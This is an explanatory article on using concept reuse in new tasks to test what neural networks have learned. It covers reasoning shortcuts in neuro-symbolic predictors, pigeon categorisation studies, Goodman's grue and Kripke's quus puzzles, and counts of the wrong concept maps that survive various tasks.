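# Reusing a learned concept in new tasks as a test of what the model learned

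## What it means for a model to learn a concept, and why reuse is a test of it

A neural network that learns a task usually also learns to sort its inputs into categories. A network that drives a car may distinguish street scenes with a pedestrian from those without one, and a chatbot may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Each such distinction is a concept. A network can perform its task well even though it has learned a different concept from the one its makers wanted, and ordinary scores do not reveal the difference. One way to detect it is to have the network use the concept in a task, combination or role for which it was not trained. Researchers have run such tests on vision systems, language models and agents that learn from reward, and psychologists ran them on pigeons long before.

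Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. A neural network reports whether a camera image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. A fixed rule then tells the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training the network receives only the correct decision for each image, not which of the two was present. Suppose its "red light" output comes on for both red lights and pedestrians. Because the rule joins its conditions with an "or", the car still stops when the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, and every training answer is right. The mistake matters once the rule changes, for instance to let the car pass a red light in an emergency.

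### The name of a concept and its meaning

A concept is a distinction that a model draws among its inputs and uses in producing its outputs. If a network's internal state differs between wet and dry roads but its outputs don't depend on the difference, the network has information about wet roads but no concept of them. The intended meaning of a concept is the distinction that the people who trained or named it wanted the model to draw. A wrong concept is one that fits the training task but draws a different distinction from the intended one. A wrong concept can still be clear and useful. For a car that only has to decide when to stop, "pedestrian or red light" is a clear category and arguably more useful than "red light".

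In a conventional program, people can safely tell what a variable means from its name, because the programmer who names it also writes the code that sets it. In a trained network, the programmer chooses the names but training determines what the variables represent, so the two may not match. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to add two digits. A programmer would set up ten symbols for the possible values of the left digit and ten for the right, expecting each to take on its intended meaning. The network may instead use the first ten for the right digit and the other ten for the left, since the sum is the same either way.

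The swap does little harm in sums, but in the car a similar error undermines whatever people build on the concept. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would apply only to the output labelled "pedestrian", which may not track people.

### How a model can hold a concept

The driving network holds its concepts as named intermediate outputs. Marconato and colleagues study neuro-symbolic predictors, a family of systems that work in two stages. A neural network maps the raw input to values for a short list of concepts, and a layer of logical reasoning computes the answer from those values and from rules people wrote beforehand. Anyone can look up the value the system assigned to "red light" for a given image. One can also detach the first stage and connect it to other rules. The prospect of such reuse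 is one of the design's attractions, but reuse is also when a wrong concept leads to wrong answers.

Most networks have no labelled slot for a concept, but a concept may exist as a pattern in their activations, the lists of numbers they compute between input and output. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the concept off the activations. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, did this with artificial images in 18 classes. Each class had an invented name, such as "dax" or "blick", and combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. They counted a network as having the concept "horizontal" if a probe could learn to tell horizontal layouts from the others. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether that information affected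 the network's answers, Lovering and Pavlick removed from the activations the direction that best separated one concept from its alternatives. Removing a concept that helps define a "dax" should have reduced the network's accuracy in naming dax images to chance, while removing any other concept should have had no effect. The networks did well on the tests of whether concepts track the images, stay separable and recur across classes, but failed the tests of whether concepts cause the network's answers. Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the failures reflect a problem with the networks or with the test methods, since their removal method erases only information that a linear classifier can read, and they applied only its first step.

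A model may also show a concept only as a disposition in its behaviour. A chatbot that declines to plan a burglary but helps a locksmith with a stuck door behaves as if it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not anybody has located the distinction inside it. The evidence is then its answers to many different requests. Philosophers and psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the standard view is now that concepts are a type of mental representation, something physical that carries content, rather than abilities. Lovering and Pavlick avoid the choice by asking what a system does and why, and treating the form in which it stores its concepts as secondary. The choice matters for testing because an engineer can copy a named output unchanged into a new system, or leave a layer of activations untouched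 while replacing what comes after it, but can do neither with a disposition. The only option then is to give the whole model a new task.

### Looking beyond the training task

Developers normally test a model on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, but this often fails to reveal that the model has learned a wrong concept. If "pedestrian or red light" leads to the right decision on every kind of scene in the training data, it will also do so on new scenes of those kinds. Marconato and colleagues warn that training accuracy will not expose such a concept and that test accuracy may not either.

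Out-of-distribution testing uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as snowy roads for a car that learned to drive in sunshine. It overlaps with reuse testing, which is any check that requires a model to use a concept learned in one task in another task, combination or role. But a score on snowy roads measures the whole system, and it may fall because the images are blurred even if the car's concept of a pedestrian is sound. A reuse test can also be hard on familiar images, such as scenes from the car's own training set, as long as the rule that turns concepts into decisions is new.

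Many such checks involve fine-tuning, which means further training a network on new examples after it has already learned one task. Fine-tuning is the usual way to adapt a large model to a new purpose, but it changes the internal settings of the network being tested, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Pigeons and philosophers

The oldest experiments of this type used birds. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed hungry pigeons colour slides of varied scenes, half of which included a person. The pigeons earned grain only for pecking at slides with a person in them. Delius, Emmerton and colleagues recount in *Picture-object recognition in pigeons* that the birds were pecking more at these slides after about 700 trials. Herrnstein and Loveland then showed the pigeons 80 new slides, and the birds immediately preferred the ones with people, which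 memory of particular pictures could not explain.

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with eleven pigeons and three concepts: trees, bodies of water, and one woman whom a photographer followed for about a year. Each experiment used between 1,600 and 1,840 photographs. The experimenters chose many of the negative examples to mislead the pigeons. The pictures without trees included a stick of celery and a vine on a cement wall, and the pictures without water were often shiny, smooth or blue, or showed snow and ice. After about 75 training sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions with only new pictures.

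Each pigeon's score was the chance that it pecked faster at a picture containing the concept than at one without it. Machine learning researchers call this measure AUROC. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Each bird's median score on new pictures, averaged across birds, was 0.853 for trees and 0.790 for both water and the woman, about the same as in ordinary training sessions. The pigeons did clearly better than chance in 103 of 108 sessions.

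*Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a machine learning survey, cites the person experiment as an indication that pigeons can learn perceptual concepts. Delius and colleagues are more cautious. In their view, the experiments strictly show only that some pigeons learned to treat certain pictures as worth pecking and others as not, while the features the birds relied on remained largely unknown. Testing with new pictures had ruled out rote memory, but the birds could still have been using the backgrounds. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Sharon Greene found that pigeons that had learned such a discrimination were relying mostly on the backgrounds. In 1987, Edwards and Honig got birds to rely on the person by training them on matched pairs of pictures that showed the same background with and without a human figure, so that the background could not help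 them tell the pictures apart.

A related experiment shows that stimuli chosen as new may be nearly familiar to the subject. In a matching task, a pigeon sees a coloured sample and must peck whichever of two other keys has the same colour. Pigeons that learned this with red and green went on to do reasonably well with yellow and blue, as if they had grasped the idea of sameness. But *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons tend to code yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the habits they had learned for the old colours would have been enough. A test can also underestimate what pigeons have learned. They shy away from unfamiliar things, and *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that a drop in accuracy on new stimuli may come from the novelty itself. The more general problem behind these practical ones, which the philosophers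 Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke made famous, is that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that having a thought requires being able to reuse its parts in other thoughts, which he called the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot, and who has an idea of what it is to be heavy, must also be able to think that the kettle is heavy. If they have an idea of the stove, they must be able to think that the stove is hot. A person who could think "the kettle is hot" but none of these related thoughts would not really have the parts of that thought.

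The difficulty is deciding how much recombination to require. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, show that Evans's wording leaves this open. If a thinker must manage every grammatical combination, ordinary people may not qualify, even if absurd combinations such as "Caesar is prime" are excluded. If one further combination is enough, almost anything passes. Evans conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that actual thought only approximates, and *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version. Anyone who designs a recombination test for a neural network must also decide how many combinations to require, and human performance is a fairer standard than perfection.

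Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar observation in 1988. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. That person may still be unable to think that whales are mammals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the explanation is that the two thoughts about John and Mary consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and each part makes the same contribution to both. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They accepted that a network could implement a system of recombinable symbols, but Lovering and Pavlick observe that they gave no way of telling when one had. The tests with "dax" and "blick" are an attempt to provide one.

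Recombination tests whether a model has a reusable part, but that part may not have its intended meaning. The car's category "pedestrian or red light" might combine correctly with "on the left" and "far away" and still be the wrong concept. A new combination can reveal the error only if pedestrians and red lights require different answers.

### The kinds of reuse

The simplest reuse test changes only the inputs, as the pigeon experiments did. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on city streets in daylight might be tested on a country road at night. Recombination tests combine familiar concepts in new ways. A network that has seen green cubes and red balls might be shown a red cube. Lovering and Pavlick included a version of this in their study. In one setting, a probe learned "horizontal" only from images of the class "dax". They then tested the probe on classes with other shapes and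 outlines, where it would be likely to fail if it had learned only how one shape looks in a horizontal layout.

A more demanding test uses the concept in a different task. In frozen reuse, the concept stays fixed while the task changes, as when engineers keep the car's two outputs and apply a new traffic rule to them. If the new rule is correct but the car still makes mistakes on familiar scenes, the concepts are at fault. In refitted reuse, engineers train some or all of the model further on the new task. They might fine-tune the driving network to write captions for street scenes, then check whether the captions confuse people with traffic lights. Good captions would be ambiguous evidence, because the extra training may have corrected a concept that was wrong before. Probing falls between the two. Lovering and Pavlick kept three of their five networks as earlier training had left them,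 but they still had to train the classifiers that read those networks, and a classifier can learn things the network had not.

A concept can also take on a new role. For example, a language model that correctly defines "metaphor" can be asked to pick out the metaphors in a list of sentences, and then to write one. A person who understands the word can usually do all three, but nothing in a model's training ensures that a model that can do one can do the others.

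Finally, a model may have to use a concept it learned for one goal to pursue another. Suppose a warehouse robot was trained to grip fragile goods gently and now has to sort them onto a padded shelf. If it learned "shiny" instead of "fragile", it may still have handled every wine glass and steel pan safely, because a gentle grip doesn't damage a pan. In the new task, it would put the pans on the padded shelf with the glasses.

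## Why no single pass or failure settles the meaning

A warehouse robot that had learned "shiny" instead of "fragile" would fail the padded-shelf test, but one that had learned "made of glass" would pass if the goods were wine glasses and pans. Adding china cups would make that second robot fail, but a robot that had learned "glass or china" would still pass, and might then leave a violin on the bare shelf.

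Passing a set of tests does not prove that a model has the intended concept unless the tests cover every possible case. Otherwise, another concept can match the intended one on every test item and differ from it on an item outside the set. Each pass rules out only the concepts that would have failed that test. An engineer can test all four cases of a traffic rule that depends on two yes-or-no values, but nobody can test a pedestrian detector on every possible image.

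Many of the remaining rivals look contrived, but two famous examples from philosophy show how hard it is to say what is wrong with them.

### Grue

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman posed what he called the new riddle of induction. Suppose a gemmologist has examined many emeralds before some time t, say the end of 2030, and all of them were green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald the gemmologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the first new emerald examined after t should be blue under the first hypothesis and green under the second.

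The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so nothing in the form of the words shows which to use for predictions.

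Goodman called words like "green" projectible, meaning that people can properly extend them from observed cases to new ones. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the term to ethical outlooks trained into language models. Goodman's own solution was to prefer the hypothesis with the better entrenched words when two hypotheses have equally good records. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue". A language model trained on human writing may pick up some of this human habit, but a network that has seen only labelled photographs has no history of using either word.

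The date is not essential to the puzzle either. "Pedestrian by day, lamp post by night" fits every daytime test of a pedestrian detector.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke published the second example in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, and if they meant quus, the answer consistent with their past use is 5. The same doubt applies to ordinary words such as "table". Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which covers any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair that is.

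Kripke's sceptic goes further than Goodman. She grants that we know everything about the person's past behaviour and state of mind, and asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. Saying that the person learned a general rule does not answer her, since the words of the rule are open to the same doubt. Neither does saying that they would have answered 125 all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and a quus-like function could differ from addition only for those numbers. People also make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry may mean addition and get it wrong, or may mean some odd function and get it right, and their habits of answering fit both descriptions.

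Kripke thought it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything, and proposed that correct use depends on a community whose members correct one another. People who test a model can leave most of this aside, because they set the standard of correctness themselves and mainly want to know how the model will behave on inputs they have not tried. But errors are still ambiguous, since a model that gets a sum wrong may be making a mistake in addition or correctly computing a different function.

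Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, looked for quus-like behaviour in language models. Longer numbers are a natural test because the rule for adding them is the same. The models they trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers up to the lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should get worse gradually, as its memory or precision ran out, rather than suddenly.

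In another experiment they wrote the rule into the prompt (add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, repeat) and asked the model to show every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 to 0. With a constant error rate per digit, Qwen would have fallen to about 48 and Llama to about 25, so Qwen's decline is only somewhat steeper than occasional slips would explain, while Llama's is far steeper. But the careless-adder account does not fit Qwen well either. It carried out every step of the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, so its right answers were poor evidence that it could follow the rule.

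### Which rivals to take seriously

No learner treats all concepts as equally likely. Children do not hesitate between plus and quus, and a neural network's design and training also favour some concepts over others, a tendency known as its inductive bias. So not every conceivable rival is a serious one, but whether this reassures a tester depends on which concepts the bias favours.

The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested in 1969 that evolution built this useful bias into our sense of similarity, because noticing green things helped our ancestors more than noticing grue ones would have. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what happens to this reply when the learner is a network with no such ancestry. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda can lead a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first attributed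 such errors to noise in the training data, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on doctored images classified ordinary new images well. When they removed the features responsible, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate. The networks had apparently been using real, predictive patterns that people cannot perceive. A concept built on such patterns could pass every test that a human thought to set.

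Networks can still resemble people in some respects. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes the biases of large language models as soft preferences rather than hard limits, and argues that some of them match properties of human language, though models need not share all human biases. Designers can also add biases on purpose. Barman and colleagues tried six published ways of helping models with longer sums. Many extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse.

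Another reply is that simpler or more natural concepts deserve preference. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different and so is "worse by a disjunction". James Shaw has recently defended a related view that relies only on everyday ideas of regularity. Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both properties of objects and mathematical functions. Simplicity also depends on the language used. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that "all emeralds are green" is the complicated hypothesis to a speaker of grue and bleen. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that a remedy for "grue" alone would not be enough, since the riddle concerns legitimate conjectures in general.

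How simple a concept is for a network depends on the network's internal code, which nobody chose. In English, "pedestrian or red light" looks more complex than "red light" because it is a disjunction. But the driving network only had to learn when to stop, so one signal for "something to stop for" may well be simpler for it than two separate signals. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong concept.

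The most practical reply is that a test only has to exclude rivals that the learner could plausibly have acquired. Edwards and Honig showed pigeons matched photographs, which excluded one plausible rival, the background, but not the fanciful ones. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the same idea to explain why exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will keep getting haiku wrong in the same way. Because human misunderstandings are few and structured, examiners can find a small set of "keystone" questions that only a person who understands the concept will answer correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that such exams are valid for language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

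That condition is slightly stronger than necessary. For each misunderstanding a model might have, the test needs only one question that the misunderstanding would cause it to get wrong. Teachers know the usual misunderstandings from years of marking, but nobody has a comparable list for models. So a model that passes probably has the intended concept, provided the tester has thought of all the plausible alternatives.

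### When the task is at fault

Failures are ambiguous too. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, following the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material may perform badly because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away successes.

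The new task may require something besides the concept. To test whether a model can tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs", a researcher can ask it which sentence is more grammatical or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Answering the question also requires the model to understand an instruction and reply with a number. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding methods for testing grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. The more demanding methods produced lower scores, and the gap was widest for models that were smaller or had less training, so a weak model's failure is especially hard to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another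 person's mistaken belief. A model that could not answer in the required format might still assign the right probabilities to the possible answers.

A model may also fail because it has done too little computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as the user allows. Millière and Rathkopf show it completing a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, although its training had not changed. One mechanism can also interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network had formed a general method for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

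With enough ingenuity, one can excuse any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf suggest accepting the excuse only if the extra demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. A dispute over analogies shows how these conditions apply. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. One way to decide would be to test counting alone. If a model could reliably find the letter two places along in the shuffled alphabet but still failed the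 analogies, counting would not explain the failure.

Whether a result counts as a failure sometimes depends on what the test is for. Barman and colleagues had models turn a word problem into a formula and then apply the formula to a matching problem with new quantities. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 matching problems with ordinary quantities, but only 90 with much larger ones. Barman and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the rule. For someone testing whether the model understood how the quantities in the problem are related, the large numbers are a distraction, and the formulas are better evidence.

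### How much one result should change our minds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, covers passes and failures together. Suppose that a model has either the intended concept or one particular wrong concept, and that we start with even odds. Let a be the chance that a model with the intended concept passes the test, and b the chance that a model with the wrong one passes. Then:

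- after a pass, the probability of the intended concept is a / (a + b);
- after a failure, it is (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Intended concept passes | Wrong concept passes | Belief in intended concept after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

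A 90% pass rate is no evidence for the intended concept if a model with the wrong concept would pass as often. If the wrong concept passes 70% of the time, a pass barely changes the odds, but a failure halves the probability we assign to the intended concept. The last row shows a task with heavy extra demands, which even a model with the right concept usually fails, so a pass is strong evidence that the model has the concept, while a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

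Repeating a weak test helps only if the results are independent. If a model passes 90% of the time when it has learned the intended concept and 70% of the time when it has learned a different one, it takes nine independent passes to raise belief that it learned the intended concept from 50% to 90%. But a robot that has learned "glass or china" will pass nine tests with wine glasses as easily as one, so those passes are not independent.

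The arguments about bias and simplicity concern the odds, before any test, that the model learned the intended concept. If training made the wrong concept nine times as likely as the intended one, a pass on the best test in the table only brings the odds to even. For a learner with unfamiliar biases, any estimate of these starting odds is partly a guess.

The formula also assumes that there is only one rival. Suppose we give 45% to the intended concept, 45% to the known wrong one, and 10% to an unknown rival that passes exactly as often as the intended concept. One pass on the best test raises belief in the intended concept to 75%, but no number of further passes can raise it above about 82%. Passes gradually eliminate the known rival but leave the odds between the other two at 45 to 10. Only a test where those two concepts give different answers can change those odds.

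## When a new task exposes a wrong concept

Neuro-symbolic predictors like the driving system reason from a written rule. Anyone who can read the rule can work out, before running a test, which wrong concepts would pass because the rule hides their errors.

Researchers call a wrong assignment of concepts a reasoning shortcut if it still gives the right label on every training example. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed how to count the shortcuts that a task allows. The equation behind this count also gives the exact condition under which a reuse test misses a wrong concept.

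### The pass condition

Let g be the true concept values of an image, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no". The concept map α takes g to the values the network assigns, which may differ from g. If the network has the intended concepts, α(g) = g for every g. Let β_t be the rule for task t, which turns concept values into an answer.

The correct answer for an image is β_t(g), while the system's answer is β_t(α(g)). If engineers keep the concepts frozen and change only the rule, the system therefore passes task t exactly when

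β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every g in the test.

A badly wrong concept can still satisfy this equation, as long as the network never confuses two cases that need different answers. A task is distinguishing if the equation fails on at least one tested case. Whether a task is distinguishing depends on which wrong concept the network learned, because a rule that exposes one error may hide another.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues mainly assume that each image determines its concept values, so that no picture could equally well show a pedestrian or an empty road, and that each combination of concept values has exactly one correct answer. They also assume that the written rule is correct, that the network's list of concepts matches the real one, and that training data are unlimited. Under these assumptions, they prove that the number of concept maps with a perfect training score equals the number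 of functions α that satisfy the equation for every g in the training data. One of these maps is always the intended one, and the rest are shortcuts. The theorem covers maps that assign one definite set of values to each g.

The concept maps that still give correct answers are easy to count when the data include every combination of concept values and the network is flexible enough to learn any map. The combinations are first grouped by answer. In a group of n combinations, the network can report each one as any of the n, which gives n^n possibilities. Multiplying these numbers across the groups gives the total. With several tasks, two combinations belong to the same group only if they share an answer on every task.

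### The car under three rules

The driving example has four kinds of scene. The table shows the correct answer for each under the original rule, under an emergency rule that depends on pedestrians alone, and in a third task where the car only has to log red lights.

| Scene | Stop for either | Emergency: stop for pedestrians | Log red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | go | go | no |
| Red light only | stop | go | yes |
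| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | no |
| Both | stop | stop | yes |

Under the original rule, the empty road is the only scene where the car should go, so the network has to report it correctly. It can report each of the other three scenes as any of those three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit the rule, and 26 of them are wrong.

The emergency rule separates "red light only" from the two scenes with a pedestrian. Those two still share their answers on both tasks, so 2 × 2 = 4 maps remain. The three wrong ones all detect pedestrians correctly but make mistakes about red lights when a pedestrian is present. In one of them, the "red light" output comes on for both red lights and pedestrians. The emergency rule cannot expose this error because it does not use the "red light" output. It does expose the more dangerous error, in which the network reports a red light instead of a pedestrian and the car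 drives on.

The third task depends on red lights alone, and it separates the last two scenes. Only the intended map now fits.

These numbers assume that the tester tries all four scenes under each new rule. If the tester tries the emergency rule only on a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, the network has two acceptable ways to report that scene but still has three for each of the other two stop scenes, so 18 of the 27 maps pass. The tester therefore has to choose a good rule and also include the cases where that rule conflicts with the wrong concept.

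*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) warns that a correct final answer does not prove that a system interpreted its symbols as the user specified. The count shows that this is also true of the emergency task.

### Extra tasks in training and in testing

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues propose using the extra tasks for training rather than testing. They train a network on several tasks at once, so that it has to find concepts that work for all of them. They prove that this has the same effect as training on a single task that combines the rules of all the tasks. A map that fails any one of the tasks no longer gets the best possible score.

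The same equation applies to a test because it describes the map and the rule, regardless of when the rule is introduced. In training, it determines which maps a perfectly trained network could end up with. In a frozen test, the network already has its map, and the equation determines whether that map gives wrong answers. A car must have one of the four remaining maps whether it learned both rules together or learned from the original rule and then passed a complete emergency test.

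Once a network has trained on the emergency rule, that rule can no longer serve as an independent test. The count also applies only if training succeeds, because a network that still makes mistakes on its training tasks may have a map that was not counted.

### Errors that every test shares

Adding tasks doesn't always help. For example, a rule on three yes-or-no concepts might depend only on whether the number of yeses is odd, a property called parity. Of the eight combinations, four are odd and four are even. A model can read each combination as any of the four in its group and still answer correctly, so 4^8 = 65,536 maps from true to learned concepts fit the training data, even though the data include every combination.

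A second task might turn a lamp green for odd and red for even, and a third might charge different prices for the two. Neither task removes any maps, because every map that survived the first task preserves parity and therefore anything that can be calculated from it. A task that asks for the value of the first concept is far more useful and leaves 256 maps. A task that also asks for the value of the second leaves only the intended map, because parity and two of the values determine the third.

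The network that swaps the left and right digits is a similar case. It can add any two digits, multiply them, name the larger one, and decide whether they are equal, all without error. Subtraction exposes the swap for every pair of different digits. Given 7 − 2, for example, the network answers −5 instead of 5.

Addition, multiplication and the other two tasks share a symmetry, meaning a change to the inputs that leaves every answer the same. Tests can't expose a wrong concept if they all share its symmetry, however many there are and however different they look. Someone choosing a new task should therefore identify which confusions all the existing tasks would miss, and look for a task that would reveal them. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes two shortcuts as the same failure if they differ only by such a symmetry.

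Checking only for swaps of two concept values can miss a wrong concept. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, constructed a case where no such swap is consistent with the task but a longer cycle is. Rock, paper, scissors has this property. Suppose a network learns to recognise the hand gestures only from who won each round. If it swapped rock and paper, it would get the winner wrong whenever the two met. But if it read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it would name the right winner every time.

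A small example in the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues shows how hard it can be to choose a second task by intuition. A network reads pictures of digits one at a time and learns from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 if it read the 5 as the digit that brings the total to 9. The second sum allows six ways to read the 3 and the 2. The table gives the number of maps from pictures to digits that remain after each choice of tasks.

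| Tasks on the same two pairs | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets both the sum and the product right, although Marconato and colleagues write that the two together leave only the intended map. Multiplication has the same symmetry as addition, but the comparison breaks it.

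New cases of the same task can also expose a wrong concept. If the addition task also includes 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the network has to read the 5 correctly, and therefore all the other digits too. Pairs of identical digits are especially useful because one misreading cannot cancel another.

### Do networks learn these shortcuts?

A count shows which errors are possible, but training might still favour the intended map. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this on three-bit parity and on adding two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They compared three ways of combining a network with a rule. DeepProbLog calculates the answer from the concepts using probabilities. The Semantic Loss penalises the network for breaking the rule, and a further neural layer produces the final answer. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

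For each method, the concepts were checked in 30 models with almost perfect scores. On parity, all of the models had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those trained with the Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. This is less surprising given that more than 10^78 maps are consistent with addition when the network reads both digits at once.

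The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers made the networks process each input separately. In the addition task, the same network reads each digit on its own, so it cannot mix up the two. It also has to read pairs of identical digits correctly, which settles the value of every digit. In the three-bit task, the only error still possible is flipping every bit, but flipping three bits changes the parity. With two bits, flipping both would have kept the parity the same, and the shortcut would have survived. Whether a test can expose a wrong concept therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the rule.

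Separate reading doesn't help much when the training data are selective. In another experiment, the networks learned addition from only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The even pairs gave four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. All four stay correct if the network reads 0, 2 and 4 as too high by some amount and 6 and 8 as too low by the same amount. With a shift of 5, for example, it reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. The odd digits allow a similar trick. The shift can be anything from 0 to 5 on each side, which gives 36 maps. (An appendix to the paper puts the number at 49, but its own equations allow only 36.)

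The researchers scored the networks with F1, which combines the share of a network's positive reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 100. With the Semantic Loss, the average F1 was 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. The other two methods scored 85.1 and 98.1 for the sums, and also scored below 1 for the digits. Such low digit scores are expected, because any shift other than zero makes the network misread every digit on that side.

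One new pair, 0 and 1, would expose all 35 shortcuts. The total would be too high by the sum of the two shifts, so the answer is right only if both shifts are zero. The pair 0 and 5 is a worse choice because the even shift raises the first digit and the odd shift lowers the second, so the total is still right whenever the shifts are equal. This includes the case where the network has exchanged the even digits for the odd ones.

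In theory, labeling the images of 4s and 9s should also be enough, since this fixes both shifts. But adding these labels left the digit F1 at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, and raised it to only 21.5 for the Semantic Loss. Adding a penalty that encouraged the networks to use all the digits raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5, respectively. The theorem describes what a perfectly trained network could have learned, but real training may not find the one map that remains.

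### Addition and multiplication together

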